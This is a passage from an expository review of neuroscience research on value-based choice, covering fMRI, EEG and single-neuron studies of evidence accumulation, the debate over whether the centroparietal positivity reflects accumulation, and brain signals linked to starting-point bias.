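Human studies more often report on the ventromedial prefrontal cortex (vmPFC), a neighbouring region near the midline of the brain. Its activity often follows value, but *The influence of contextual reward statistics on risk preference* describes a dispute about which value. Some results suggest that it follows the difference in value between the chosen and unchosen options, and others that it follows their average. In the model, the difference drives the choice, while the average favours neither option. Many experiments can't separate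 the two signals. For example, if the value of the unchosen snack stays at 4 while that of the chosen one rises from 6 to 8, both the difference and the average increase.

### Slowing a choice down

*Overt visual attention modulates decision-related signals in the frontal cortex*, by Blair Shevlin and three colleagues, is the most direct attempt to separate inputs from integrators in people. They used functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI), which measures changes in blood oxygen. Because fMRI is too slow to follow an ordinary snack choice, they made the choices much slower.

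People chose between two "food lotteries" without knowing what they contained. Each lottery held three to six foods with different chances of being drawn. Every four to eight seconds, the screen showed one food drawn from each lottery, and participants could watch as many draws as they liked before choosing. They watched about six on average, so a typical choice took more than half a minute. The main analysis included 20 people with usable eye-tracking data.

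The team calculated two quantities from each person's food ratings. Sampled value was the difference between the two foods on the screen, and accumulated value was the sum of the earlier differences. If the first three draws favour the left lottery by 4, −5 and 3 points, the accumulated value at the third draw is −1, while the sampled value is 3. The team ignored the signs because they were looking for evidence in favour of either choice. The order of the foods kept the two quantities almost unrelated, with an average correlation of 0.07.

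People were more likely to stop and choose when the accumulated value was large, as the model predicts. Each point of difference in the last draw influenced the choice about four times as much as a point from the earlier draws. Some of this gap would appear even with perfect memory, because a decision ends when a sample pushes the total over the threshold, and that sample tends to be one in which noise favoured the choice. People may also have partly forgotten the earlier foods.

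The team expected sampled value in the vmPFC and the striatum, a deeper structure involved in reward. They expected accumulated value in three other regions: the pre-supplementary motor area (pre-SMA), which helps to prepare movements, the dorsolateral prefrontal cortex (dlPFC), and the intraparietal sulcus, a groove in the parietal cortex. They also calculated a version of each quantity that gave more weight to the foods a person had looked at longer. These are the main results:

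| Region | Sampled value | Accumulated value | Accumulated value weighted by gaze |
|---|---|---|---|
| vmPFC | Positive, but not significant (p = 0.062) | Negative | Positive |
| Striatum | None | None | Positive |
| Pre-SMA | None | Positive | Positive |
| dlPFC | None | Positive | None |
| Intraparietal sulcus | None | None | None |

Activity in the pre-SMA most closely matched what is expected of an integrator, followed by activity in the dlPFC. The evidence for input signals was poor, since the vmPFC signal narrowly missed significance and the striatum responded to sampled value only when it was weighted by gaze, and that response was negative.

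The parietal result depends on the analysis. When the team estimated how much each person discounted the food they weren't looking at, instead of assuming they ignored it completely, accumulated value did appear in the intraparietal sulcus, as well as in the pre-SMA and dlPFC. It appeared there again in an analysis that weighted early and late draws differently. The main analysis included accumulated value with and without gaze weighting together. Because the two overlap, a region that responds to what they share may not show a clear effect of either. The overlap also makes the opposite signs in the vmPFC hard to interpret.

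### Could it be difficulty, time or the unchosen option?

Difficulty is unlikely to explain the pre-SMA result. The pre-SMA became more active as accumulated value grew, but a region that responds to difficulty should become less active, because a large accumulated value means that one lottery is clearly ahead.

Elapsed time is harder to rule out, because accumulated value tends to grow with the number of draws. The team used gaze to separate the two. Suppose the left food is worth 7 and the right one 3. If someone spends 70% of the time looking at the left food, the gaze-weighted difference is 0.7 × 7 − 0.3 × 3 = 4. If she spends 30% of the time on it, the difference is 0. A region that only tracked time would respond the same way wherever she looked, but the pre-SMA responded to the gaze-weighted total even after the analysis accounted for the unweighted one.

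This argument is not conclusive, because the gaze-weighted total also tends to grow with the number of draws and the analysis had no separate term for time within a trial. A region whose activity followed only time could therefore seem to respond to both totals. A second, exploratory analysis tested whether activity was higher when the person had looked more at the lottery that was ahead. This test is more helpful because that measure has much less reason to increase with time. The pre-SMA also showed this effect, as did the striatum.

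The value of the unchosen option may explain some of the negative results. When the difference between two foods is large, one of them usually has a low value. Neurons that track the value of individual foods could then make a region less active as the difference grows.

Another possibility is that the pre-SMA signal reflected preparation to move as the choice approached, because people answered by pressing a button with the left or right index finger. The team accepts that other regions might have shown the signal if people had answered with their eyes. That would fit the monkey experiments, where the best evidence came from an area that helps control eye movements.

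The results also need repeating in a larger group. A reviewer of *Overt visual attention modulates decision-related signals in the frontal cortex* noted its low statistical power, although each person contributed about 380 observations. The main analysis tested four quantities in each of five regions, and the statistical correction applied within each region rather than across all 20 combinations. We would expect one or two of the 20 to look significant by chance, and seven did, though several only narrowly.

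### Disturbing the frontal eye field

Brain scans and recordings can't show whether a signal affects the choice. In *A causal role for the right frontal eye fields in value comparison*, Krajbich and four colleagues used magnetic pulses to reduce activity in the right frontal eye field, a region that helps direct the eyes and attention. They stimulated this region in 23 people and, for comparison, the top of the head in another 22. Everyone then made 180 choices between two foods that were either both rated high or both rated low.

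People in the comparison group were more likely to choose a food the longer they looked at it, and this effect was stronger for highly rated pairs, as the attentional model predicts. In the group with frontal eye field stimulation, the effect was no stronger for highly rated pairs than for low-rated ones. In the fitted model, a smaller discount on the food the person wasn't looking at accounted for this. Thresholds, non-decision times and the time people spent looking at each food hardly differed between the groups. The frontal eye field therefore seems to influence how strongly attention weights the input, rather than how much evidence people require.

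Difficulty and time on task can't easily explain this result, because the researchers changed the brain activity themselves and both groups faced the same kinds of choice. But the stimulation might have made people attend more to the food at the edge of their vision without changing where they looked. This shift in covert attention would make the discount look smaller even if the frontal eye field plays no part in comparing values. *Covert attention dynamically shapes decision making* (Li, Chan and colleagues, 2026) measured covert attention during choices and found that it weakened the link between gaze and choice.

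### Recordings from inside the human brain

Electrodes implanted in some patients' brains for medical reasons can measure activity much faster and more locally than fMRI. *High-frequency broadband activity in a distributed set of regions encodes subjective value* (Zeng, Meng and colleagues, 2026) used such recordings to separate value signals from difficulty signals during risky choices. Both signals appeared in the lateral prefrontal cortex, the anterior insula and the middle temporal gyrus. The value signal lasted longer in the lateral prefrontal cortex, while the difficulty signal was stronger in the other two regions.

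Within each region, the value and difficulty signals came mostly from different recording sites. fMRI averages over far more neurons, so if one study finds value in a region and another finds difficulty there, they may be detecting different groups of neurons. The region may therefore represent both. The long-lasting value signal could reflect neurons that integrate evidence or neurons that keep representing the same value. To tell these apart, researchers would need to change the evidence during the choice, as in the food lotteries.

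Another set of recordings seems to challenge gradual accumulation. UCSF's *Brain Activity Can Predict a Risky Decision Before It’s Made* (2026) describes two neighbouring brain areas that oppose each other until one prevails. According to a longer news report in Chinese, 千龙网's *面对选择，大脑是如何拍板的* (2026), six patients played a video game in which they could enter or skip corridors containing treasure and bombs. One part of the orbitofrontal cortex became more active before they entered a corridor, and another part about two centimetres away became more active before they skipped one. When the choice was easy, one signal prevailed almost at once, but when it was hard, the two alternated several times before the patient acted, which looked more like switching between two states than a gradual change.

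This pattern could easily occur in an input to the integrator, though it would be a problem for the model if the orbitofrontal cortex were the integrator itself. A player who thinks about the treasure, then the bombs, then the treasure again would produce evidence that keeps changing direction, like the monkeys comparing sweetness and then probability. Another region could still be adding up that evidence. To test this, researchers would have to record from the orbitofrontal cortex and a candidate integrator, such as the pre-SMA, at the same time, and check whether the second signal keeps its level when the first one flips.

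## Whether rising EEG activity shows evidence accumulating

Electroencephalography (EEG) measures voltage on the scalp hundreds of times a second, so it can show whether activity builds up during a snack choice that takes a second. fMRI is too slow for this, and few people have electrodes implanted in their brains. But EEG locates activity poorly, and each electrode picks up a mixture of signals from different brain areas and processes.

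The EEG signal that researchers most often read as accumulated evidence is the centroparietal positivity (CPP), a positive voltage over the middle and back of the top of the head that grows before a response. Frömer, Nassar and colleagues (2024), in *Common neural choice signals can emerge artefactually amid multiple distinct value signals*, list three marks that led researchers to this reading:

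- After the options appear, the CPP rises higher and peaks earlier when the choice is easy.
- It peaks around the time of the response, as expected if decisions end at a threshold.
- In the last few tenths of a second before the response, it builds up more gradually when the choice is hard, and so is higher than in an easy choice.

The third mark follows from the second, although it seems counterintuitive. Suppose the running total climbs from 0 to 10 in 0.4 seconds when the choice is easy and in 0.8 seconds when it is hard. At 0.2 seconds before the response, the total is 5 in the easy choice and 7.5 in the hard one. Because both totals end at 10, the one that climbs more slowly must be higher beforehand.

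### Snack choices in a scanner

In *Neural correlates of evidence accumulation during value-based decisions revealed via simultaneous EEG-fMRI*, Pisauro, Fouragnan and colleagues (2017) recorded EEG and fMRI at the same time, using EEG for timing and fMRI for location. Twenty-one hungry people rated 80 snacks from −5 to 5, then made 400 choices between snacks whose ratings differed by one to four points, with 1.25 seconds for each choice.

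The team fitted each person's behaviour with a variant of the diffusion model in which accumulated evidence can also leak away or grow faster as it builds up. They used the fitted model to calculate the average path of the accumulated evidence before a choice, then looked for electrodes whose voltage followed that path between 0.6 and 0.1 seconds before the response. Nine electrodes near the midline did, with an average correlation of 0.68. At each person's best-matching electrode, the correlation averaged 0.90.

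The voltage at these electrodes rose more slowly before slow responses and, less clearly, when the ratings were close. It approached a common level at the time of the response. People with a steeper average rise chose the higher-rated snack more often. The build-up was absent when people looked at the pairs without choosing, but present when they judged which item was larger.

The team used the signal from each person's best electrode to predict fMRI activity trial by trial and so locate the signal's source. Activity in the posterior-medial frontal cortex varied with the EEG signal, even after controlling for the value difference, the response time and the appearance of the pictures. This region is close to the pre-SMA, where Shevlin and colleagues found accumulated value in their food lotteries.

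Other studies with similar methods locate accumulation in different regions. *Gustatory Cortex Is Involved in Evidence Accumulation during Food Choice* reports it in the insula and the neighbouring operculum, but only when the analysis used the energy of the EEG signal instead of the raw voltage. For perceptual decisions, Wongtrakun, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *The role of human intraparietal sulcus in evidence accumulation*, link the CPP to the parietal cortex. Several regions may be involved, but the location found also seems to depend on how researchers turn an EEG trace into a prediction for fMRI.

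The correlation of 0.90 is weaker evidence than it looks, because the team picked the electrode that matched best and any two curves that rise for half a second will correlate strongly, whatever produced them.

### Slower choices between consumer goods

Frömer and colleagues gave people more time, up to four seconds for each choice. Their 39 participants chose between pairs of consumer goods and typically took about 1.7 seconds. Afterwards they saw every pair again and rated how much they liked it as a whole, how confident they were in their choice and how anxious they had felt while making it. The team combined these ratings with the values of the goods into two scores, one for how attractive the pair was and one for how hard the choice was.

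Overall value and difficulty were related to different signals. Activity over the back of the head was higher after an attractive pair appeared, most clearly about 0.7 seconds later. This signal was timed to the pair's appearance, not to the response. It can't be evidence for either item, since overall value favours neither. Difficulty was related to activity before the response, over both the front and the back of the head. But this activity peaked more than half a second too early to reflect reaching a threshold, and it was stronger in easy choices than in hard ones, the reverse of the third mark.

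The CPP itself also failed the test. Between 0.7 and 0.2 seconds before the response, it was larger when people responded quickly, and the same happened in a second experiment with 39 people. In slow choices it peaked long before the response. Plotting the trials one by one showed why. On every trial, a positive voltage appeared about 0.35 seconds after the pair appeared, however long the person took to choose.

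When Frömer and colleagues kept only the choices made within 1.25 seconds, as in the snack experiment, a pattern much like the usual one reappeared. They therefore suspected that the ramps in earlier studies came from two separate voltages that overlap when people respond quickly.

### How two fixed voltages can look like a ramp

Suppose that no evidence accumulates, and that the electrode measures the sum of two voltages that are identical on every trial. The appearance of two snacks triggers the first, which starts 0.2 seconds later, climbs steadily to 6 units at 0.5 seconds and falls back to zero at 0.8 seconds. The second starts 0.3 seconds before the key press and climbs steadily to 9 units at the press. The table shows their sum for three response times, with time counted back from the response.

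| Response time | 0.6 s before | 0.5 s | 0.4 s | 0.3 s | 0.2 s | 0.1 s | At the response |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 s | 0 | 0 | 0 | 2 | 7 | 12 | 13 |
| 0.8 s | 0 | 2 | 4 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 |
| 1.0 s | 4 | 6 | 4 | 2 | 3 | 6 | 9 |

In the 0.6-second choices, the two voltages add up to a steep ramp. In the 0.8-second choices, the first voltage fades while the second grows, so their sum is a gentler ramp, which is higher than the steep one from 0.5 to 0.3 seconds before the response. Both ramps peak at the response. When time is measured from the appearance of the snacks, the summed voltage rises higher and peaks earlier in the faster choices. All three signs of accumulation therefore appear even though nothing is accumulating.

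The gentler ramp also ends at 9 instead of 13, which a researcher could easily mistake for a threshold that falls over time. Over the window that Pisauro and colleagues used, the ramp correlates at 0.99 with a straight line. The two voltages separate only in the one-second choices, with a dip between them.

Frömer and colleagues tried to separate the two voltages with a method that Ehinger and Dimigen (2019) describe in *Unfold*. Because response times vary, the two voltages overlap by different amounts on different trials. A regression can use this variation to estimate one voltage tied to when the snacks appear and another tied to the response. In the example, subtracting the first voltage leaves 0, 0, 0, 0, 3, 6 and 9 in both of the top rows, so fast and slow choices no longer differ.

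The team applied this correction to four earlier datasets, one from the snack experiment by Pisauro and colleagues and three from perceptual tasks. In the perceptual tasks, 40 people looked for the odd object in a ring, 17 judged which of two overlaid patterns had more contrast, and 17 judged whether a set of circles was redder or bluer on average. All four datasets originally showed the usual build-up before the response, steeper for fast or easy decisions, but after the correction none showed a significant difference between fast and slow or easy and hard decisions.

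Frömer and colleagues don't rule out that the CPP sometimes reflects accumulation. They mention a 2012 experiment in which people had to notice that a pattern was fading. When the experimenters briefly made the pattern stronger again, the CPP dipped, then resumed its climb as the fading continued. Overlap alone can hardly explain this, because the dip followed a change in the evidence.

### A real ramp would disappear too

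O'Connell, Parés-Pujolràs and colleagues (2025), in *Regressing away common neural choice signals does not make them artifacts*, object to the correction because it assumes that every signal has a fixed shape and occurs at a fixed time from either the appearance of the options or the response. Accumulation fits neither assumption because it starts soon after the options appear and ends at the response, so it lasts longer when the decision is slow.

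They simulated a real ramp of this kind and ran the same analysis on it. The regression assigned the early part of the ramp to the appearance of the stimulus and the late part to the response. Subtracting the early part then removed much of the real difference between fast and slow decisions.

For example, the numbers in the top two rows of the table could also come from a real accumulator that starts 0.2 seconds after the snacks appear and climbs to a threshold that falls from 13 to 9. The regression uses only the recorded numbers, so it would give the same result as before and remove a real difference.

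Frömer and colleagues had anticipated part of this objection. In their simulations, accumulation remained in the data after the correction, tied to the stimulus, the response or both. O'Connell and colleagues answer that a real difference split between two estimates can be too weak in each to reach significance. Frömer and colleagues had also let the stimulus voltage vary between fast and slow trials. In the contrast data, this produced a strange difference before the stimulus changed. The simulated ramp produced the same difference, but simulated fixed voltages did not.

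The correction removes the build-up whether or not it was real, so it can't show which is true. This answers one objection to the perceptual CPP, but it doesn't show that the ramps in those four datasets were evidence accumulation.

O'Connell and colleagues rely on other evidence that the centroparietal positivity (CPP) reflects accumulation in perceptual decisions. Time pressure changes the CPP's height just before the response, in line with the thresholds that models estimate from behaviour, even after controlling for response time. Small random changes in the evidence alter the CPP's build-up and predict what people do next. One accumulation model, fitted to behaviour, reproduces the CPP's average course and how it changes with difficulty, accuracy and time pressure. Some of these findings may have other explanations, but O'Connell and colleagues know of no other account that covers them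 all.

The two groups largely agree about value-based choices. The results from slow choices between consumer goods don't depend on the correction, and O'Connell and colleagues call them compelling evidence that the CPP does not track the comparison of values that leads to a key press. They suggest that the CPP reflects the earlier step of recognising the products, which would finish well before the response, however long the comparison then took.

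The build-up in EEG activity during Pisauro's snack choices is therefore hard to interpret. It may combine recognition with preparation for the key press. The passive-viewing control doesn't exclude this, because people who don't have to choose have less reason to attend to the pictures and no key to press. The brain may also compare snacks differently when it has 1.25 seconds instead of four, but nobody has shown this.

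### Letting signals stretch

O'Connell and colleagues say that a fair correction must at least allow signals to stretch with response time. The closest thing to an answer from the first group is *Brain responses vary in duration* (Skukies, Schepers and Ehinger, 2025). Ehinger helped develop the original correction and co-wrote the 2024 paper.

The new method lets the shape of a brain response change smoothly with its duration while correcting for overlap between responses. In simulations where responses stretched, it recovered their shape better than simple averaging did, even though duration and overlap were perfectly correlated. In EEG recorded while people looked freely at pictures, overlap explained most of the apparent effect of duration, but some of the effect remained.

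The paper doesn't discuss the dispute over the CPP, and its simulations contain no accumulation to a threshold. Skukies and colleagues also left open what happens when the effect of duration differs between conditions, as it might between easy and hard choices. The method meets the minimum requirement, but someone still has to test it on simulated accumulation and then on the disputed datasets.

The original correction doesn't always remove the whole effect. In *Neural decision dynamics underlying reinforcement learning and working memory*, where people learned which responses earned rewards, the CPP rose more steeply on trials with a higher estimated drift rate. Part of this effect survived the correction, but not the part from 0.4 to 0.2 seconds before the response. Since the correction can weaken real effects, one that survives is fairly good evidence of activity related to the drift rate.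 But these people were recalling learned responses, which is quite different from comparing the values of two snacks.

Accumulated value may also appear in a different EEG signal. In *Alpha oscillations and event-related potentials reflect distinct dynamics of attribute construction*, HajiHosseini and Hutcherson (2021) asked 50 people whether they wanted to eat various foods, sometimes while focusing on health or trying to reduce their cravings. According to their fitted diffusion model, the influence of taste should peak after about 0.52 seconds in an input signal and 0.63 seconds in the accumulated total. The voltage after each food appeared matched the input signal (correlation of 0.89) better than the accumulated total (0.77).

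The running total better matched a fall in alpha waves (rhythms of roughly 10 cycles per second). Taste influenced this fall more when it mattered more for the person's current goal, as expected of a running total that guides the choice. However, the predicted curves for the input and the running total are only about a tenth of a second apart, so it is hard to tell reliably which one an EEG signal reflects by matching it to the curves.

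### Accumulated evidence or confidence

Frömer and colleagues suggest that the signal related to difficulty may reflect people monitoring their own decisions, for example by judging how confident they are. Such monitoring is hard to separate from accumulation because confidence normally rises and falls with the evidence.

*Common neural choice signals reflect accumulated evidence, not confidence* describes an attempt to separate confidence from accumulated evidence in a task with right and wrong answers. The experimenters changed people's prior beliefs in a way that altered their confidence but not their accuracy, and hardly changed their response times. The CPP was larger when people reported more confidence, as both accounts predict. But it didn't change when prior beliefs altered confidence, which suggests that it reflects evidence used to form confidence rather than confidence itself.

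A perceptual study by Grogan, Vermeylen and colleagues (2026), *A single evidence accumulation process informs perceptual choices and subsequent confidence reports*, gives similar evidence. People judged the direction of moving dots and then reported their confidence in their own time. Behaviour alone couldn't show whether the choice and the confidence report came from one accumulation process or two. The CPP predicted confidence several hundred milliseconds before the choice, and a single-process model reproduced this best. However, the comparison with the neural data was qualitative and assumed that the CPP is an accumulation signal.

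The picture is more complicated when evidence arrives in separate pieces. In *Dissociable encoding of evolving beliefs and momentary belief updates*, Parés-Pujolràs, Kelly and Murphy (2025) showed 20 people up to ten small patterns, one every 0.4 seconds. Each pattern's position was a clue to which of two sources was producing the patterns, and the source could change without warning. This task was also perceptual, with no values to compare.

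The CPP rose briefly after each pattern, in proportion to how much that pattern should have changed the person's belief, regardless of the direction of the change. The running total appeared instead in beta waves over the two sides of the motor cortex, which show which hand a person is preparing to use. The CPP therefore behaved more like an input signal, while the beta signal behaved like an integrator. When the CPP was unexpectedly large after a pattern, the beta signal shifted more and that pattern had more influence on the choice.

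*Perceptual glimpses are locally accumulated and globally maintained at distinct processing levels* reports a similar division when bursts of moving dots alternate with gaps. The CPP rose temporarily during each burst, and more steeply when the motion was stronger. It may therefore add up evidence within one continuous look and pass the result on, instead of keeping the total for the whole decision. An ordinary task with one stimulus and one quick answer can't distinguish these two roles.

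### An experiment to tell the readings apart

None of the experiments on confidence or separate samples asked people what they wanted. Researchers could fill this gap by using EEG with the food lotteries that Shevlin and colleagues studied with fMRI. Suppose the draws favour the left lottery by 4, 2 and 1 points on one trial and by 4, −3 and 1 on another, and that the third draw shows the same two foods both times. Recognising the foods, liking the pair and comparing their values should then produce much the same activity after that draw. Both trials also have the same number of draws, so elapsed time can't explain a difference in activity between them.

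If the latest input is the same but the accumulated totals are 7 and 2, a signal that integrates evidence should differ between the two totals until the next draw, while a signal that reflects only the latest input should not. The same comparison tests a rival theory called extrema detection, in which people wait for one sample strong enough to decide on, without adding up the evidence. *Probing the role of sequential sampling and integration in decisions* compares this theory with accumulation in a perceptual task, and neither model captured every feature of the brain's preparation for movement.

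People should answer only after a cue tells them which hand to use for each lottery. Until then they can't prepare a particular key press, so the overlap between the stimulus and response voltages matters much less. This design would also show whether the beta signal tracks the accumulated evidence only when people know which hand they will need.

Someone with a total of 7 will also be more confident than someone with a total of 2. To separate accumulated value from confidence, the experimenters could tell people before some blocks that their earlier choices had matched their ratings unusually well, and before others that they had matched poorly. This should change people's confidence without favouring either lottery. A signal of accumulated value should then differ between totals of 7 and 2 but not between blocks, whereas a confidence signal should change with both.

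## Brain activity linked to a biased starting point

If someone leans towards chocolate before she has seen which snacks are on offer, her brain activity should already reflect that lean. A drift bias should make no difference until she starts evaluating the snacks. Fan, Gold and Ding (2020), in *Frontal eye field and caudate neurons make different contributions*, spell out these predictions for neurons that follow the decision variable, and add one for unequal thresholds:

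| Source of the bias | Activity before the options appear | Activity during evaluation | Activity at the decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | Higher for the favoured option | Rises at the usual rate | Reaches the usual level |
| Drift | No difference | Rises faster for the favoured option | Reaches the usual level |
| Thresholds | No difference | Rises at the usual rate | Stops at a lower level for the favoured option |

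Neural recordings could distinguish a biased starting point from unequal thresholds, which choices and response times alone can't do. Activity for the favored option would start higher if the starting point were biased, and stop at a lower level if the thresholds were unequal.

The table applies only to an integrator. If a region that supplies the integrator's input becomes slightly more active before the options appear and stays that way during the choice, the integrator adds the extra input at every moment. This produces a drift bias, even though the difference in activity began before the options appeared. To identify a biased starting point, researchers therefore need to know what kind of signal they are recording as well as when it changes.

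Most of the evidence comes from perceptual tasks in which one answer earns a larger reward. The best test with goods that people wanted involved albums, snacks and magazines.

### Choosing between rock and jazz

Lopez-Persem, Domenech and Pessiglione (2016), in *How prior preferences determine decision-making frames and biases in the human brain*, asked 24 people to rate 432 items on a 101-point scale. The items were foods, music albums and magazines, and each domain had four categories, such as jazz and rock for music. The researchers mixed the categories during the rating task and did not mention them.

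Participants made choices in the scanner in blocks of nine. Before each block, the screen showed two categories, and every choice in the block was between an item from one and an item from the other. Participants knew that they would receive one of their chosen items from each domain and stay in the laboratory to eat, listen to and read them.

The team measured a person's prior preference as the difference between her average ratings of the two categories. In 84% of cases, this measure agreed with the preference she stated after the scan.

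People chose the item from their preferred category, such as a rock album over a jazz album, 65.7% of the time. If only the ratings of the individual items mattered, they would have chosen equally rated items from the two categories equally often. They were also 357 milliseconds faster when they chose from their preferred category. In a diffusion model with no drift, a 65.7% share corresponds to a starting point 31% of the way from neutral to the threshold. In the team's regression, an item from the less preferred category needed a rating about 11 points higher to be chosen half the time.

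Inaccurate ratings could produce a similar bias in choices. Suppose someone gives rock albums an average rating of 70 and jazz albums an average of 50, and a fifth of the variation within each category is error. If she rates one album of each kind at 60, the best guess is that the rock album is really worth 62 to her and the jazz album 58. She would then choose rock more often because of a real difference in value, which the model should represent in the drift rate.

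The response times count against this explanation, because the bias was smaller in slow choices. The team also compared a model without bias with six biased models, three in which the bias changed the starting point and three in which it changed the drift rate. Each set of three had one model with a constant bias, one whose bias could differ between the 12 pairs of categories, and one whose bias was proportional to the category preference. Inaccurate ratings would produce roughly the last kind of bias in the drift rate.

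There was a 99.7% probability that the starting-point models described more people in the population than the alternatives did. In the best of them, the head start was proportional to the category preference. However, none of the models allowed both starting-point and drift bias, unlike the best model of Gesiarz and colleagues' factory experiment, so some drift bias may have been present here too.

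Another 23 people did the same task while the team tracked their eyes. Their bias was almost identical, at 15.5 percentage points and 341 milliseconds. They looked longer at whichever item they chose, but overall they looked no longer at items from the preferred category. Gaze therefore can't explain the bias, and a model that included an effect of gaze but started from a neutral point failed to reproduce it.

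The best model had a biased starting point and a small effect of gaze. Its θ of 0.94 means that people discounted the item they weren't looking at by only 6%, compared with 70% in the original study by Krajbich and colleagues. The 6% estimate may be unreliable, because the team averaged the drift rate over each trial instead of letting it change with each look. The conclusion about the starting point is safer, since it is also supported by the finding that people looked at both categories equally.

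### The vmPFC before the options appear

Lopez-Persem and colleagues then looked for brain activity linked to the starting-point bias. In the scanner image taken two seconds before the options appeared, the vmPFC, the ventral striatum and the left hippocampus were more active in blocks with a stronger category preference. The values of the items in the previous trial did not explain this difference.

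The statistical support was weakest for the vmPFC. The effects in the striatum and hippocampus remained significant after correction for testing the whole brain, but the vmPFC effect did so only when the team restricted the test to a small area that earlier studies had linked to value. The restriction is reasonable because the team chose the area independently of its own data. However, the analysis included only 20 of the 24 people, and the result needs to be replicated.

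Even a reliable correlation wouldn't show that the vmPFC sets the starting point. The team correlated vmPFC activity with how strongly a person preferred one category, whichever category that was, but a starting point also has a direction. If the vmPFC is equally active before a block in which someone strongly prefers rock and one in which they strongly prefer jazz, some other signal must specify which category the starting point favors.

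Someone who much prefers rock to jazz can also expect easier choices, and people were more confident about which of two categories they preferred when their average ratings of the two differed more. Lopez-Persem and colleagues note that other studies have found that vmPFC activity reflects confidence as well as value. The higher baseline may therefore reflect confidence about the coming choices without influencing them.

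The evidence would be more convincing if the baseline also predicted behaviour from trial to trial within a block, which comparing blocks can't show. The category preference is constant within a block, so a higher baseline on one trial should make the person more likely to choose rock on that trial, especially if she responds quickly.

### The vmPFC during the choice

Once the two albums appeared, vmPFC activity increased with the rating of the album from the preferred category, even when the person went on to choose the other one. Studies usually find that vmPFC activity follows the value of the chosen option. But people in this study chose from their preferred category on 78% of trials, so a signal for the preferred category can easily be mistaken for a signal for the chosen item. When the team separated the two, activity in the vmPFC and ventral striatum followed the difference in value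 between the preferred and less preferred categories, not between the chosen and unchosen items.

However, the value of the album from the less preferred category had no clear effect on vmPFC activity on its own, although it influenced choices just as much. The team suggests that the vmPFC contains two signals, one for the difference between the values and one for their sum. If the rock album is worth 60 and the jazz album 50, the signals add up to (60 − 50) + (60 + 50) = 120. The jazz album's value cancels out, which leaves twice the value of the rock album. A model with both signals fitted the activity better than one with only the value of the album from the preferred category, but the team proposed the two-signal model after seeing the results.

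None of this activity looked like that of an integrator, because it didn't ramp up towards a threshold. The vmPFC also doesn't look like a simple input to an integrator elsewhere, because the baseline difference lasted through most of the choice. An integrator that summed this difference would produce a drift bias, whereas the behaviour pointed to a biased starting point. Lopez-Persem and colleagues therefore don't believe the vmPFC carries out the diffusion process. They claim only a looser resemblance, in which prior preference affects activity before the choice and new information adds to it.

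A general preference for one kind of good can also act much later. *Neuronal origins of reduced accuracy and biases in economic choices* describes recordings from the orbitofrontal cortex of monkeys choosing between juices. When the two offers came one after the other, the monkeys were biased towards the juice they generally preferred. This bias emerged in the neural activity late in the trial, after the comparison of values. Unlike the people choosing between two visible albums, the monkeys had to remember the first offer while evaluating the second. Still, the result suggests that not every bias towards a favourite category begins before the evaluation.

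### A pathway to the subthalamic nucleus

If the prefrontal cortex biases the starting point, it has to influence the regions that control responses. One candidate is the subthalamic nucleus, a small structure deep in the brain that seems to hold back movements when possible responses conflict. Mulder, Boekel and colleagues (2013) tested whether people with a stronger connection between the vmPFC and this nucleus have a larger starting-point bias (*Cortico-subthalamic connection predicts individual differences in value-driven choice bias*).

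In this perceptual task, sixteen people judged whether dots were moving left or right after a cue that favoured one direction. In some blocks, a correct answer earned eight points in the cued direction and two in the other. In other blocks, the rewards were equal but the cued direction was correct 80% of the time. Both cues made people choose the cued direction faster and more often, mainly through a shift in the fitted starting point.

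The team estimated the strength of the connection from brain scans that measure how water moves along nerve fibres. People with a stronger connection had a larger shift in starting point when the rewards were unequal (a correlation of 0.58), but not when one direction was more likely (−0.03). With only 16 people, the first correlation is very imprecise, and its true value could plausibly be anywhere from about 0.1 to 0.8.

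Every estimated path between the two regions passed through the striatum. However, the bias was not related to the strength of either the connection from the vmPFC to the striatum or the one from the striatum to the subthalamic nucleus. This makes the correlation harder to explain as a simple chain in which a stronger link passes on more of the value signal. The scans also show only anatomy, so they can't show whether or when people used this pathway during the task.

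The two human studies disagree about what the vmPFC does. Lopez-Persem and colleagues argue that its baseline activity matters specifically for choices about value, because cues that shifted the starting point in earlier perceptual experiments had not affected that activity. But Mulder and colleagues picked their vmPFC region because it had been active in the same 16 people with both kinds of cue, including cues that changed only the probabilities. The studies may disagree partly because the centres of their vmPFC regions are about 2.5 centimetres apart.

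### Unequal rewards in monkeys

Recordings from single neurons can test the predictions more directly than fMRI. In *Integration of Sensory and Reward Information during Perceptual Decision-Making* (2010), Rorie, Gao and colleagues recorded from 82 neurons in the parietal area LIP while two monkeys did the moving-dots task. A quarter of a second before the dots appeared, each of the two targets changed colour to show whether choosing it correctly would earn one or two units of juice.

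Before the dots appeared, the neurons fired more if the target in their response field offered the larger reward, and less if the other target did. This difference was still present when the dots appeared, as a biased starting point predicts.

The rewards changed the starting point, with little or no effect on drift. When the team compared trials with the same strong motion, activity rose at the same rate for the first 200 milliseconds of accumulation, whichever target had the larger reward. On average, activity seemed to rise more slowly towards the target with the larger reward, but this was because the average for that target included more trials with weak motion. The monkeys often chose it even when the motion was weak, but chose the other target mostly when the motion was strong.

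However, the neurons also fired more when both targets offered the larger reward, even though this hardly affected the monkeys' choices. Activity before the evidence appears can therefore reflect value without biasing the decision, and it is unclear whether the vmPFC baseline biases the decision or only reflects value.

Fan and colleagues found a different pattern with a similar perceptual task. They recorded from 149 neurons in the frontal eye field and 140 in the caudate nucleus, a part of the striatum, in three monkeys. The larger reward stayed with the same direction for a block of trials. The monkeys could answer whenever they were ready, so the team could fit a diffusion model to both choices and response times. They then looked for each fitted bias in the neurons' activity.

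The rewards changed the model's drift rate and relative thresholds. The drift rate usually favoured the answer with the larger reward, but the thresholds often favoured the one with the smaller reward, which partly offset the drift bias. The team looked for signs of both unequal thresholds and a biased starting point in the recordings.

In frontal eye field neurons that distinguished between the two choices, the reward changed how quickly activity rose, and this change was larger in sessions with a larger fitted drift bias. The correlation was 0.55 with activity aligned to the start of the motion and 0.48 with activity aligned to the eye movement. It was not significant within any single monkey, so it may partly reflect differences between the three animals.

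Neurons in the caudate nucleus showed no such positive relation. This negative result is weak evidence, because most of the caudate recordings came from two monkeys whose drift biases were small and varied little. In earlier work by the same group, electrical stimulation of the caudate changed the monkeys' reward biases, so the region probably contributes to them in some way.

Activity in the frontal eye field and the caudate did not match the bias in starting point or thresholds. Before the motion began, about 46% of frontal eye field neurons and 63% of caudate neurons changed their activity depending on which answer had the larger reward, which could easily be mistaken for a biased starting point. But in the frontal eye field this activity mostly favoured the larger reward, while the fitted thresholds tended to favour the smaller one. Activity just before the eye movement didn't consistently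 match the fitted thresholds either.

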